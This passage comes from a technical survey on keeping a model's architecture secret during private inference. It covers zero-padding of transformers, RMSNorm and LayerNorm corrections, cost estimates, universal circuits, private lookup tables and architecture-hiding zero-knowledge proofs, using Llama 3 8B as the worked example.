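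In protocols that mask these values, such as GAZELLE, the server can pad with zeros. The security proof then covers the padding, because two models padded to the same sizes leak the same information. The 2007 design has no such proof, and Sadeghi and Schneider class it as obfuscation in *Generalized UCs for PF-SFE with Application to Data Classification* (2008).

Later papers mostly mention padding without measuring it. Juvekar and colleagues write that GAZELLE could pad its layers and add extra ones "at a computational expense". *Cheetah* also suggests adding "null layers". *NeurObfuscator* (2021) uses similar changes against a different attacker, who infers a network's architecture from traces of the hardware running the network. It widens layers and filters, inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged, and repeatedly adds zero to the results. In MiniONN, padding every 3 × 3 filter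 to 5 × 5 would hide the filter size but nearly triple the number of weights.

*POLYDNN* (Derbeko and Dolev, 2021) aims to hide the architecture from the cloud providers that run a model, not from the client. The model's owner adds "pseudo"-nodes at random positions and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The providers can't detect this because they hold only secret shares of the weights, and a share of zero looks like any other share. Setting only the incoming weights to zero would not always work, because a sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Derbeko and Dolev replace the activation functions with polynomials and warn that the degree of the combined polynomial may still hint at the architecture. For example, two layers with polynomials of degree 30 give a combined degree of 900.

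### Padding a transformer without changing its output

Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, prove that a transformer can be enlarged without changing its output if certain new weights are set to zero. They developed this method to grow models during training, but a server can use it to pad its network and leave the added parts untrained.

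| What the server enlarges | Which new weights must be zero |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward width | The weights leading from the new neurons back to the token's vector |
| Number of heads | The weights leading from the new heads back to the token's vector |
| Hidden dimension | The new entries in the input table, and all weights that write to the new entries of the token's vector |
| Number of layers | The last matrix in each half of the new layer |

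Each half of a transformer layer adds its result to the token's vector, so a new layer leaves the network's output unchanged if the last matrix in each half is zero. Gesmundo and Maile's proof for the feed-forward block uses ReLU, but the argument also covers Llama's SwiGLU, because a new neuron's output is multiplied by zero whatever the activation function.

Suppose the server pads Llama 3 8B from 32 layers to 40 and from a hidden dimension of 4,096 to 5,120. To keep the usual proportions, it also increases the feed-forward width from 14,336 to 17,920, the heads from 32 to 40 and the sets of keys and values from 8 to 10. A client of the hybrid protocol could still do all the counting in the earlier reconstruction, but it would get the padded sizes and conclude that the model has up to 14.9 billion parameters instead of 8.03 billion.

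The size of each head can stay at 128. Enlarging it takes more care because attention divides its scores by the square root of the head size. Gesmundo and Maile compensate by multiplying the key weights by the square root of the ratio of the new size to the old. In Llama, the frequencies of the position rotations also depend on the head size, so the server would have to keep the old frequencies for the real entries.

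### The correction for normalization

The hidden dimension is the hardest size to pad, because normalization averages over the whole vector, including the padding. RMSNorm, the version in Llama, divides each entry by the root mean square of all d entries and multiplies it by a trained gain gᵢ:

yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(m + ε), where m = (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the server pads the vector with zeros to width D, the sum of squares stays the same but the divisor becomes D, so the mean square falls to (d/D) · m. To correct for this, the server multiplies the gain by √(d/D) and ε by d/D:

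√(d/D) · gᵢ · xᵢ / √((d/D) · m + (d/D) · ε) = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(m + ε)

For example, with ε = 0 and a gain of 1, the vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). The padded vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a mean square of 6.25 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Multiplying that result by √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 gives (0.85, 1.13, 0, 0).

Gesmundo and Maile give the correction for the gain but omit ε. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its proof, although two of its appendices leave the square root out of the gain factor.

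The corrected ε could itself reveal the true width. If the normalization step treats ε as a public constant, a client that expected 10⁻⁵ and found 8 × 10⁻⁶ could infer that d/D = 0.8, and so that d = 4,096. The server can avoid this by multiplying everything it writes to the token's vector by √(D/d), here about 1.12. This returns the mean square to its original value, so the standard ε is correct again, and the mean square stays in the range for which the designers fitted any polynomial approximation of the inverse square root. The gain still needs the factor √(d/D).

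Padding with zeros works because it changes the mean square by the same factor for every token. By contrast, *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) notes that widening a model by copying some of its entries can't preserve the output of RMSNorm. The copied entries make up a different share of the sum of squares for each token, so no fixed gain can correct for them.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and BERT use, subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 5), whose mean is 4, into (−1, 1). Padding the vector with two zeros lowers the mean to 2 and changes the result to (0.47, 1.41, −0.94, −0.94). No fixed gain can correct this, because the shift in the mean depends on the token.

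Wang and colleagues pad with the mean instead. Padding (3, 5) to (3, 5, 4, 4) keeps the mean at 4, so LayerNorm turns the added entries into zeros. Multiplying by √(2/4) then restores the first two entries to −1 and 1. The server can produce the added entries without knowing the token. It extends the matrix that writes to the vector, giving each new entry the average of the weights for the existing entries.

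The original BERT normalizes after adding each sublayer's output to its input. For such models, the *LEMON* method works only if the new width is a multiple of the old one, so it could widen a BERT from width 768 to 1,536 but not to 1,024.

### What the padding costs

If the feed-forward width stays in proportion to the hidden dimension, the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the dimension. Padding from L layers of dimension d to L′ layers of dimension d′ therefore increases the linear work by

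(L′/L) · (d′/d)²

and the element-wise non-linear work by

(L′/L) · (d′/d).

For the padded Llama 3 8B and a 100-token prompt, this gives:

| | Original | Padded | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers' matrices | 6.98 billion | 13.63 billion | 1.95 |
| SiLU evaluations per token | 458,752 | 716,800 | 1.56 |
| Attention scores | 10.2 million | 16 million | 1.56 |
| Layers in sequence | 32 | 40 | 1.25 |

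The growth in total running time depends on the bottleneck. Non-linear steps dominate most private protocols for transformers, so running time is more likely to grow by a factor near 1.56 than one near 1.95. On a slow connection, where the parties mostly wait for each other's messages, the factor could be closer to 1.25. A developer who wants to hide only the layer count can keep the widths unchanged, and all four figures then grow by a factor of 1.25.

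### Why the real cost moves in steps

Under homomorphic encryption, the overhead of padding rises in steps because each ciphertext has a fixed number of slots. In GAZELLE, padding a layer from 3,000 outputs to 4,096 adds no ciphertexts, because both sizes take two. Garbled circuits grow with every ReLU, so the 1,096 additional ReLUs would take another 6 megabytes.

In *Cheetah*'s cost model, if both sides of a matrix are longer than n, the number of slots in a ciphertext, the server does as much work for a matrix product as if it split the matrix into n × n blocks. Each block takes n − 1 rotations and either n multiplications or a small multiple of n. The model allows fractions of a block, but a server that works in whole blocks has to round up.

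With 2,048 places, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes four blocks. Adding one row and one column raises this to nine, which is enough for any size up to 6,144 × 6,144. Padding the matrix to 5,120 × 5,120 therefore multiplies the work for this product by 2.25, although the number of entries grows only by a factor of 1.56.

A whole layer of Llama 3 8B fills exactly 52 blocks if the server places the query, key and value matrices side by side. The padded layer takes 102. Over 40 layers, the linear work grows by a factor of 2.45, compared with 1.95 in the smooth formula. The server could have chosen a hidden dimension of 6,144 and a feed-forward width of 18,432 for the same 102 blocks, as long as it kept 8 sets of keys and values. The same linear work would then hide a wider range of models, although the joint steps would still grow.

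In other layouts, the number of ciphertexts increases at different sizes. In Themis, padding the hidden dimension to 5,120 would increase a 128-token prompt from 16 ciphertexts to 20 if the layout left no gaps. If the layout reserved a power-of-two number of slots for each token, padding to either 5,120 or 8,192 would take 32 ciphertexts.

### Size classes

A developer with several models can define a few standard sizes and pad each model to the smallest size that fits. The client then learns only the size class. A class with 40 layers, a hidden dimension of 5,120, a feed-forward width of 17,920 and 40 heads has room for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. All four use SwiGLU and heads of size 128, so the joint steps would look the same to the client.

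The size class wouldn't hide Llama 3 8B among these four models, however, because the client splits its own text into tokens and can tell a vocabulary of 128,256 from one of 32,000. Adding dummy rows to the smaller embedding tables wouldn't help, since the client still needs the right tokenizer. Size classes work better for a developer whose models share a tokenizer than for one who wants to hide which public model it has fine-tuned.

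Wider classes hide more but require more computation. Suppose a developer's models range from 1 billion to 1,024 billion parameters, and each class allows r times as many parameters as the one below. Padding a model to the top of its class multiplies its linear work by between 1 and r. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average multiplier is (r − 1) / ln r. The last column shows what the client learns if all classes are equally likely.

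| Ratio between classes, r | Number of classes | Average linear work | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 20 | 1.20× | 4.3 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 1.44× | 3.3 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 2.16× | 2.3 bits |
| 32 | 2 | 8.9× | 1 bit |
| 1,024 | 1 | 148× | None |

These figures apply only if all models have similar proportions. A deep, narrow model in a class with fewer, wider layers would need much more padding, or wouldn't fit at all.

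There is little point in hiding the parameter count more thoroughly than the model's answers do. Li's knowledge probes estimate it from those answers to within a factor of 3.2 in either direction, about a tenfold range. Padding to size classes with a ratio of 10 would therefore reveal little beyond what a client could learn from the answers, and would raise the average linear work to 3.9 times the original. Wider classes would add more work, mostly to hide a number that the client can estimate anyway.

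The added computation also depends on how often clients use each model. Padding Llama 3 8B to the size of Llama 3 70B increases its linear work tenfold and its element-wise work fivefold. Putting both models in one class makes the average linear work per query 5.3 times as large if 90% of private queries go to the small model, but only 10% larger if 90% go to the large model.

### What padding can't hide

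Padding leaves the network's answers unchanged, so it can't hide anything that a client can infer from them. If the service returns complete lists of scores, the rank of a matrix built from those lists still reveals the true hidden dimension. If the width were padded from 4,096 to 5,120, the client would count 5,120 entries in the joint steps but find a rank of 4,096, so it would also learn how much of the width was padding.

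The activation function stays visible too, because a dummy neuron uses the same function as a real one. To hide whether a network uses SiLU or GELU, the parties would have to compute both for every neuron and secretly select one result, which would at least double the work in that step. Padding can hide some changes to attention, though. If a model uses a sliding window, the server can compute all the attention scores and cancel those outside the window with a secret mask.

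The server knows where the zeros are, so it could save time by skipping the padded work. In the block layout above, only 52 of the 102 blocks in a padded layer contain real weights, so the server could finish the linear steps in about half the time. It could also skip all the matrix products in the eight dummy layers. But in an interactive protocol, the client can time each layer separately, so it would see 32 slow layers and 8 fast ones and learn the network's real depth.

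The server can safely skip the padding's computation if it waits as long as that computation would have taken. This frees its hardware for other clients but doesn't shorten the reply time. The server can't skip the padding's joint non-linear steps, because the client takes part in them. Under FHE the client takes part in no steps, so the server can run the original network, as long as the response time and the settings the client sees are the same for every network in the size class.

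A client that breaks the protocol could also detect dummy neurons by changing its share of one neuron's value and repeating the query. If the neuron is a dummy with zero outgoing weights, the scores stay exactly the same, whereas changing a real neuron usually shifts them a little. In the padded Llama, 80% of the feed-forward neurons in a real layer are real. By testing 100 random neurons in such a layer, the client could estimate this proportion to within about 8 percentage points. Shuffling the neurons between queries wouldn't prevent this, because the client needs only the proportion of real neurons, not their positions.

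Dummy neurons that cancel each other out would resist this test. The server could add two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Together they contribute nothing, but changing only one alters the answer. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) constructs larger groups of this kind to disrupt watermarks hidden in a model's weights. A protocol secure against malicious clients would prevent the test altogether.

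### Serving a published architecture

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by serving a model with a published architecture. The client then learns a configuration that anyone can look up. Only the weights need protection, and ordinary private inference protocols already protect them.

Some models fit into a published architecture with little change. Llama 3 8B almost fits into Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, a hidden dimension of 5,120 and 40 heads. But Llama 2 13B has only 13,824 feed-forward neurons per layer, compared with 14,336 in Llama 3 8B, so the server would have to remove 512 from each layer, or 3.6%. This would probably lower the model's quality slightly unless the developer trained it further. Llama 3's larger vocabulary would still show that the model wasn't Llama 2.

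Padding can't make a model with a new attention design fit a published architecture. The developer could instead distil it, training a model with that architecture to imitate the original's answers. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, although not for secrecy. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled version based on Llama's 70-billion-parameter architecture scored 70.0%. R1 is also much larger, with 671 billion parameters in total, so the gap doesn't show how much the architecture alone contributes.

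The developer could also train a new model from scratch in the published architecture. If the secret design has a compute multiplier of m, matching the original model's quality takes m times the training budget. With m = 1.1 and a budget of $1 billion, that adds $100 million. The developer would also lose any savings the secret design brings in serving the model. But a client who recognized the architecture would gain little from it. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, the new model would share no weights with the public one, so the public weights would be much less useful for constructing adversarial examples.

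Retraining is a one-time expense, while padding raises the cost of every private query. If padding adds between 56% and 95% to that cost, as estimated for the padded Llama using the smooth formulas, the total cost of padding passes the $100 million for retraining once the developer has spent between $105 million and $178 million on private queries, excluding padding. A developer with little private traffic would therefore spend less by padding.

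## Universal circuits and other ways to hide the function itself

Padding hides the exact size of a network, but the client still knows which functions it helps to compute and in what order. Private function evaluation (PFE) aims to keep the function f itself secret. A client with input x should learn only f(x) and an upper limit on the size of f. Researchers first wanted PFE for functions much smaller than a language model, such as a bank's rule for granting credit.

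The usual way to build PFE is to turn the function into data. A universal circuit UC takes an input x and a list of program bits. For every circuit f up to a given size, there is a program p_f with

UC(p_f, x) = f(x).

The client and server run an ordinary secure computation of UC, with p_f as the server's secret input. It is safe for the client to know every gate of UC, because UC is the same for all functions up to the size limit. The leakage L(M) then consists only of the size limit and the numbers of inputs and outputs. This needs no new cryptography. *Efficient and Scalable Universal Circuits* (Alhassan, Günther and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the underlying protocol is secure against malicious parties, so is the PFE protocol built on it.

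Universal circuits matter when the other party has to follow the circuit, as with garbled circuits. Under FHE, the server doesn't need a universal circuit to hide the network from the client.

### A universal circuit for two gates

Kolesnikov and Schneider (2008), in *A Practical Universal Circuit Construction and Secure Evaluation of Private Functions*, build universal circuits from programmable gates, whose truth tables the server fills in, and switching blocks, which route values. The server's program determines which of its two inputs a Y block passes on, and whether an X block passes on its two inputs straight or swapped.

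Suppose the server wants to hide a circuit with three input bits a, b and c and two gates. Gate 1 may read any two of the inputs. Gate 2 may read any two of the inputs and gate 1's result, g. The order of a gate's inputs doesn't matter, because the server can rearrange the truth table instead. For gate 1, it is therefore enough to have one Y block that picks a or b and another that picks b or c. Gate 2 needs two Y blocks to pick one of a, b and c, and two more to pick one of b, c and g. This is how the server would program two different functions:

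| Part | (a AND b) XOR c | (a OR c) AND b |
|---|---|---|
| First input of gate 1 | a | a |
| Second input of gate 1 | b | c |
| Truth table of gate 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| First input of gate 2 | c | b |
| Second input of gate 2 | g | g |
| Truth table of gate 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In both cases the client evaluates the same eight gates, six of which are switches. If the server garbles them in the textbook way, the client can't read the truth tables and so can't tell the two functions apart.

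### How universal circuits grow

This simple design doesn't scale because each gate must be able to read from every earlier one, so k gates need about k² switches, or a trillion for a million gates. A network of X blocks can share switches between gates. Five X blocks can put four values in any order, and the number of blocks needed for n values grows only as n log n.

In 1976, Leslie Valiant applied the same principle to whole circuits. A universal circuit of size n consists of two half-size ones connected by a layer of switches. Each half splits again in the same way, and together the switches give every wire of the hidden circuit its own path. There are about log₂ n levels of splitting, each with a number of switches proportional to n.

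The logarithmic factor can't be avoided because the program has to specify which earlier gates feed each gate, and identifying one of n gates takes log₂ n bits. Each switch stores one bit, so the circuit needs on the order of n log n switches. Later work has therefore improved only the constant factor.

In 2021, Liu, Yu and colleagues made the largest reduction, described in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*. They removed the many switches in Valiant's circuit whose setting is fixed in advance. Their circuit has 3n log₂ n AND gates, and they proved that no circuit of the same general design can have fewer than 2.95n log₂ n. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits*, give a lower bound of 2n log₂ n for universal circuits in general.

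| Construction | AND gates | For a circuit of size one million |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant, two-way split | 5n log₂ n | 100 million |
| Valiant, four-way split | 4.75n log₂ n | 95 million |
| Improved four-way split (2019) | 4.5n log₂ n | 90 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 3n log₂ n | 60 million |
| Lower bound | 2n log₂ n | 40 million |

Further work on the constant can therefore save at most another third. Kolesnikov and Schneider's own circuit grows as n log² n, which is worse for large n. They expected it to be up to 50% smaller than Valiant's for circuits of up to about 5,000 gates, the practical limit for PFE in 2008. But when Alhassan and colleagues compared implementations, Valiant's circuits were smaller at all reasonable sizes.

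A hidden circuit can also be built from pieces larger than two-input gates. *Breaking the Size Barrier* (Disser, Günther and colleagues, 2023) uses lookup tables with several inputs and outputs, which makes the universal circuit 1.12 to 2.18 times smaller for common functions. A second version is smaller still, by a further factor of up to 1.45, but it reveals how many inputs and outputs each table has. Someone who sees those numbers could probably recognize an adder by its three-input tables.

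The measured overhead can exceed the formula's estimate. Günther, Schmidt and colleagues found in *FLUENT* that hiding a floating-point operation required 51 to 68 times the resources, and hiding the hash function SHA-256 required 129 times. SHA-256 probably has the higher overhead because it contains many XORs, which add almost no overhead in a public garbled circuit but which a universal circuit has to hide like any other gate.

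Universal circuits are also deep, because their depth grows with the number of gates they can simulate, even if the hidden circuit is shallow. Secret sharing needs a round of messages for every level of AND gates, so a million levels at one millisecond per round would take almost 17 minutes. Garbled circuits avoid this delay because their number of rounds doesn't depend on depth.

### Hiding a sonar classifier

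*Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions* (Sadeghi and Schneider, 2009) applied the idea to a neural network. Its test case was the sonar classifier from the early padding experiments, a network with 60 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It treated each neuron as a single unit to hide, so the switches only have to connect neurons, not the thousands of gates inside them.

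Each neuron is a programmable block with up to 15 one-bit inputs. It adds up the 20-bit weights of the inputs that are 1 and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The weights and the threshold are part of the server's program. One block takes at most 1,330 gates, whereas a single truth table for 15 inputs would be equivalent to 8,192 gates.

Sadeghi and Schneider compared three versions. Version A places the network in a public grid of 5 layers with 15 neurons each, as Orlandi, Piva and Barni did in 2007. Version B puts the network's 12 neurons into a universal circuit, which hides how they connect. Version C uses a universal circuit with room for 75 neurons, so it also hides how many of them are real.

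| | Grid under homomorphic encryption (2007) | A: garbled grid | B: structure hidden | C: structure and neuron count hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates for neurons | – | 99,750 | 15,960 | 99,750 |
| Gates for switches | – | 0 | 2,304 | 27,371 |
| Traffic | 76 kB | 4.2 MB | 0.79 MB | 5.4 MB |
| Time | 11.7 s | 11.3 s | 4.0 s | 13.4 s |
| Rounds | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Version B is faster than the grid because it evaluates 12 neurons instead of 75. Versions A and C both evaluate 75, and in that comparison the switches add 27% more gates, 29% more traffic and 19% more time. In return, the client learns an upper limit only on the total number of neurons, and no longer on the number of layers or their width. A conventional universal circuit that treated every gate separately would have added 4.2 million gates for version B and 31 million for version C.

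The client of version C still learns five numbers: the maximum number of neurons (75), the maximum number of inputs per neuron (15), the bit width of the weights (20), and the numbers of network inputs and outputs. It also knows that every neuron computes a weighted sum and a threshold, because that part of the block is public.

The overhead is small partly because of the choice of network. These neurons pass on a single bit, so each switch moves only one bit. With 16-bit values, the switches in version B would grow from 192 to 3,072 gates per neuron. A neuron with 15 inputs would take about 3,420 gates by DeepSecure's count of 228 per multiplication, so hiding the wiring would nearly double the total. The limit of 15 inputs also comes from the width of the grid. If every hidden neuron read all 60 inputs, the paper's formula would give about 5,470 gates per neuron instead of 1,330.

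The comparison with the 2007 protocol is only rough. That experiment used a sigmoid activation and ran on unspecified laptops, while Sadeghi and Schneider timed circuits of the right size with threshold neurons on their own machine.

### One token of Llama 3 8B

A universal circuit for every gate of Llama 3 8B would hide even that the model is a transformer. The traffic for one token is easy to estimate under four assumptions:

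- The circuit contains only the multiplications by weights. There are about 7.5 billion per token, including those for the output table.
- Each multiplication and the addition that follows take 228 AND gates, as in DeepSecure.
- The universal circuit has 3n log₂ n AND gates.
- Each AND gate takes 24 bytes of traffic, which is the 1.5 times 128 bits that Günther and colleagues give for the best current garbling method.

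The public circuit has n = 7.5 billion × 228 ≈ 1.7 trillion gates and takes 41 terabytes. Since 3 log₂ n is about 122, the universal circuit has roughly 209 trillion gates and takes 5 petabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 46 days to transfer it. Both parties would have to start again for the next token, since a garbled circuit works only once.

The true figure would be higher because the estimate leaves out attention scores, softmax, normalization and SiLU, as well as XOR gates, which the universal circuit must simulate too. Valiant's method also lets each gate feed at most two others. In a transformer, thousands of neurons take the same number as input, so the circuit would need many extra gates to copy values.

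Other PFE protocols avoid the logarithm by using an oblivious extended permutation instead of a universal circuit. Laud and Willemson's *Composable Oblivious Extended Permutations* defines this as a secret map f that turns a list a into a list b with bᵢ = a_f(i). List a holds the gates' outputs and b holds their inputs, so f is the wiring. Some of these protocols need communication only linear in the circuit's size, but they use slow public-key operations for every gate. Alhassan and colleagues considered them less efficient for that reason. However, Disser and colleagues report that a later implementation beat universal circuits for circuits of a few thousand gates or more.

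For Llama 3 8B, such a protocol would remove the factor of 122 but probably still need tens of terabytes per token, since even the public circuit needs 41. This estimate supports the view of Rizomiliotis and colleagues that hiding the architecture adds too much overhead to be practical, at least if hiding it means disguising every gate.

### Whole layers as programmable blocks

Sadeghi and Schneider saved work by hiding connections between neurons rather than between gates. In a transformer's dense layers, even the connections between neurons don't need to be hidden, because every neuron takes every value as input and a weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection. The secret weights therefore already serve as the program for everything inside the linear layer.

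In a hybrid protocol like GAZELLE, the server can also hide the connections between layers without switches, the same way it hides a skip connection.

This leaves the joint non-linear steps. Padding can hide their number and sizes. To hide the order of the functions, every joint step could compute normalization, softmax and SiLU at full size, and the server would secretly select one result. In Llama 3 8B, which has four joint steps per layer, this would quadruple the work for softmax and SiLU and double the work for normalization, which each layer already does twice.

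The client would still learn the number of steps, their maximum sizes and the menu of functions. It could no longer tell a standard layer from one that normalizes in a different place or runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel. The model could use only functions on the menu.

### Private lookup tables for activation functions

A lookup table can hide an activation function that is not on any list of candidate functions. If the values between layers have b bits, a table with 2ᵇ entries can represent any function of one value, and the server can keep the entries secret.

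Suppose values have two bits, so all arithmetic is modulo 4, and the secret function maps 0, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 0, 1, 3 respectively. The parties hold the value 3 as two shares, with 1 held by the client and 2 by the server.

1. The server rotates the table by its own share, which gives (1, 3, 2, 0).
2. It adds a random mask, say 2, to every entry and gets (3, 1, 0, 2).
3. The client uses oblivious transfer to fetch the entry at the position of its share, counting from zero. It receives 1.
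4. The server's new share is −2, or 2 modulo 4. The shares add up to 3, which is the correct result for an input of 3.

The client sees one masked number and learns nothing about the table's other entries. It still learns the bit width, the number of values, and that the step treats each value separately. The table hides whether the function is SiLU, GELU or something unpublished, but it does not hide the multiplication that follows SiLU in a SwiGLU block.

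The traffic doubles with each additional bit of input, and the entries also get longer. An 8-bit table takes up 256 bytes, so the 458,752 activations for one token of Llama 3 8B require at least 117 megabytes. A 16-bit table takes up 131 kilobytes, which brings the total to 60 gigabytes.

Preprocessing can move most of this work out of the online phase. The scheme in *Preprocessed Private Function Evaluation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers a query to a private table with 2²⁴ entries in about 3 milliseconds, more than ten times as fast as earlier methods. This suits a service with one large secret table. The paper describes the scheme as handling thousands of queries, but a language model would need 458,752 such queries per token, which would take about 23 minutes if they ran one after another.

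### Choosing secretly among known candidates

Often the server only needs to hide which of several known functions it uses. Paus, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Practical Secure Evaluation of Semi-Private Functions*, call a function semi-private if the client knows the class it comes from but not which member it is. For example, ordinary garbling already hides whether the function is addition or subtraction, because the two circuits have the same wiring and differ only in some gates.

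If the candidates have different wiring, the parties can run all of them and select one result, as with the menu of functions above. This could also hide a choice between whole models. Running both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on every query would take slightly more work in the linear layers than padding the small model to the large one's size, so selection makes sense mainly when neither model can be padded to the other's shape. Candidates with parts in common can also share a circuit. Alhassan and colleagues describe a tool that searches for a single wiring able to imitate every candidate in a given set.

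Garbling can reduce traffic further when the garbler knows which candidate is correct. The server garbles only that candidate, pads it to the size of the largest, and sends the encrypted truth tables without revealing which wiring they belong to. The client evaluates them under every candidate's wiring, but only the correct wiring produces valid keys. The client and server then jointly select the valid result without revealing to the client which wiring produced it. Traffic grows with the size of the largest candidate rather than the total size of all candidates, but the client's computation still grows with the number of candidates.

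Stacked garbling extends this to cases where neither party knows the right candidate. The garbler generates each garbled circuit from a short random seed and XORs them into one string no longer than the longest circuit. The evaluator can try each candidate in turn by regenerating the other circuits from their seeds and XORing them out of the string.

All these methods require the client to know the list of candidates, so a frontier laboratory that wanted to use an unpublished design would have to put it on the list, where any client could read it. Secret selection can hide which public model a company has fine-tuned, provided the models share a tokenizer, but it can't protect a new architecture.

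### Hiding only some parts

With FLUENT, a tool by Günther and colleagues, a developer writes a function in C, C++ or the circuit language Verilog and marks each sub-function as public or private. The compiler puts the private ones into universal circuits and leaves the public ones as they are. Private code cannot contain ordinary loops, because running a loop would reveal that it exists, so the developer or the compiler has to write out every repetition.

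The test function calculated a car insurance premium. Some of its rules, such as discounts for experienced drivers, are common knowledge. Hiding only the critical parts made the calculation 7.7 times as fast as hiding everything. The client learns the public parts, how the parts connect, and upper limits on the sizes of the private parts.

A developer could apply the same division to Llama 3 8B by running the linear layers under homomorphic encryption and hiding only the activation function. The table gives the estimated traffic of those activations for one token, assuming 24 bytes per AND gate and a function of 206 AND gates, which is DeepSecure's count for a piecewise linear tanh.

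| Method | Traffic per token | What the client still learns about the function |
|---|---|---|
| Public garbled circuit | 2.3 GB | Everything except secret constants |
| Universal circuit | about 52 GB | An upper limit on its size |
| Private table, 16-bit values | 60 GB | Bit width |
| Private table, 8-bit values | 0.12 GB | Bit width |
| Eight candidates, all garbled | 18 GB | The list of eight |
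| Eight candidates, one set of encrypted tables | 2.3 GB, plus the final selection | The list of eight and the size of the largest |

The 8-bit table has by far the lowest overhead, even compared with the public circuit. If a model tolerates such coarse rounding, the server could hide its activation function with little or no extra overhead. Softmax and normalization are harder to hide this way because their results depend on many values. The server could put the exponential or the inverse square root into a table, but the sums around them would remain visible.

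### Proofs of correct inference that hide the architecture

Related research has greatly reduced the overhead of hiding the architecture, but for a different task. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the server proves to the client that a particular model produced the answer y for the input x, without revealing the model. The server first publishes a commitment to the model, a short string that fixes the model but doesn't reveal it. Each proof refers to this commitment, so the server can't switch to a cheaper model without being detected.

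In *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that existing schemes for convolutional networks hide only the weights and reveal the number and order of layers, filter sizes, strides and skip connections.

The reason is much the same as in private inference. Many proof systems translate the computation into a list of constraints, each of which says that the product of two sums of values equals a third sum. This format is called a rank-one constraint system, or R1CS. For a neuron with two inputs, the list could be:

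1. w₁ · x₁ = p₁
2. w₂ · x₂ = p₂
3. (p₁ + p₂) · 1 = y

With weights (2, 1) and the input (4, 5), the products are 8 and 5 and the answer is 13. The client sees the input and the answer, while the weights and products stay secret. But the client has to know the three constraints to check the proof, and they reveal that the model is a neuron with two inputs. For a full network, the constraints would reveal every layer.

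Methods that make such proofs faster may expose even more. *zkVC* (2025) describes an earlier technique that saves constraints in convolutions by adding dummy variables but works poorly for matrix multiplication. If provers use a different encoding for each type of layer, the constraints also reveal each layer's type.

Guo and colleagues have the server commit to the constraints as well as the weights, so the proof shows that secret values satisfy secret constraints. To make this commitment practical, they developed pR1CS (parametrized R1CS), a generalized format in which proving a matrix multiplication is at least three times as fast as in ordinary R1CS.

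If the constraints are secret, the server could commit to a list that doesn't determine the output. Without the third constraint above, y could be any number, and the server could "prove" an answer of 20. The server therefore also has to prove that the committed list describes a function, meaning that the input determines the output. This holds if, for example, each constraint calculates exactly one new value from values already fixed, and the last one calculates the output. In the example, the first two constraints fix p₁ and p₂, and the third fixes y. Guo and colleagues call this step a proof of functional relation.

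In tests of the scheme on VGG16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, the server took only 30% longer for a batch of 64 inputs than with BFG+23, the best existing scheme. It was 2.3 times as fast as with zkCNN, an older scheme. Both BFG+23 and zkCNN reveal the architecture. The overhead for a single input could be higher if the batch shares some of the work of proving that the architecture is valid.

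*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system for architecture-private proofs for neural networks a few months before the work that Guo and colleagues describe as the first study of such proofs. The system represents the network as a graph of matrix operations and proves each operation separately. The resulting proof would reveal the graph, so the server instead sends a second proof that a valid first proof exists.

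The same four researchers have since proposed a more direct method, zkSMART, in which the constraints connect whole matrices instead of single numbers (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*). Llama 3 8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers and one for the output, so a description of its structure would have to cover hundreds of matrices rather than billions of numbers. The server's work grows in proportion to the total size of the matrices, and the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of that size. According to the paper, the method can handle networks with up to a billion parameters, an eighth of the size of Llama 3 8B.

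### Why hidden inference remains expensive

The 30% figure doesn't imply that private inference could hide an architecture with similar overhead, because the server in these proofs knows the input. Guo and colleagues assume that x is public, so the server runs the network on ordinary numbers at ordinary speed, records every intermediate value and then proves that the values are consistent. Because it knows where each value has to go, it needs no switches. The architecture is secret only from the client, who checks a finished proof and takes no part in the computation.

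In private inference, no party knows the intermediate values. In an interactive protocol, the client has to help calculate them, and hiding the structure adds extra functions, larger tables or switches to every joint step. Under FHE, the main computational burden is the encrypted arithmetic, which a proof does not reduce.

A client that wanted both a private input and a proof could ask the server to prove that it had carried out the encrypted computation correctly. The proof would have to cover operations on ciphertexts, which in Themis include rotations and bootstrapping. A fresh ciphertext in Themis contains 152 numbers for every value it encrypts (2 × 65,536 × 38 / 32,768).
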